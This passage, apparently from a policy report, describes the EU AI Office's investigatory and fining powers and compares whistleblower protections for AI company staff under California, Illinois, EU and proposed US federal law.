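The EU's law gives a regulator more freedom to look for problems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. For a company with yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security, in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that he expected orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought having to stop using a system until someone could prove it complied might hurt a business more than a fine.

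The AI Office used these powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

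A regulator's power to evaluate a model reduces the company's incentive to avoid studying its dangers, because the regulator could discover them anyway. This power is less useful for studying how models affect people. An evaluator can measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but can't easily measure how a year of daily use affects a teenager. The company has the records needed for that study, but the AI Office would have to know what to ask for. A company can be fined for a misleading or incomplete answer, but it is unlikely to volunteer a study that nobody has mentioned.

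### Employees who report a danger

Regulators will often depend on employees to tell them what to ask about. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an executive who is accused in it. Haugen said she knew of no way to raise security risks outside her chain of command, and the channel requirement would address that problem for some of her counterparts at AI developers.

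The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data scientist who studies loneliness among chatbot users would probably not qualify. The protection also doesn't extend to giving documents to a newspaper, as Haugen did. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with creating a secure channel and making companies tell staff about their rights, but is critical of the law's whistleblower protections overall.

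California makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois did not copy that rule. It also seems to have made a drafting mistake, since its exemption from public records requests refers to employee reports under section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Until someone corrects the reference, employees might reasonably worry whether their reports will stay confidential.

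The EU protects a wider range of people. According to guidance on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has, since 2 August 2026, covered anyone with a professional relationship to an AI company, if EU law governs that relationship. An employee could, for example, report that a model posing systemic risk has poor cybersecurity. The AI Office also runs an inbox where people can report concerns and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Help Net Security describes it as meant for reports of dangers to health, fundamental rights or public trust, which is much broader than California's definition of catastrophe. According to the legal journal eucrim, the office should explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A researcher employed in San Francisco might be able to use the inbox but could not count on the directive's protection.

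Congress has considered filling the gap. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill, introduced in May 2025, that would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

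A separate federal bill could replace the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require risk plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. The office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.
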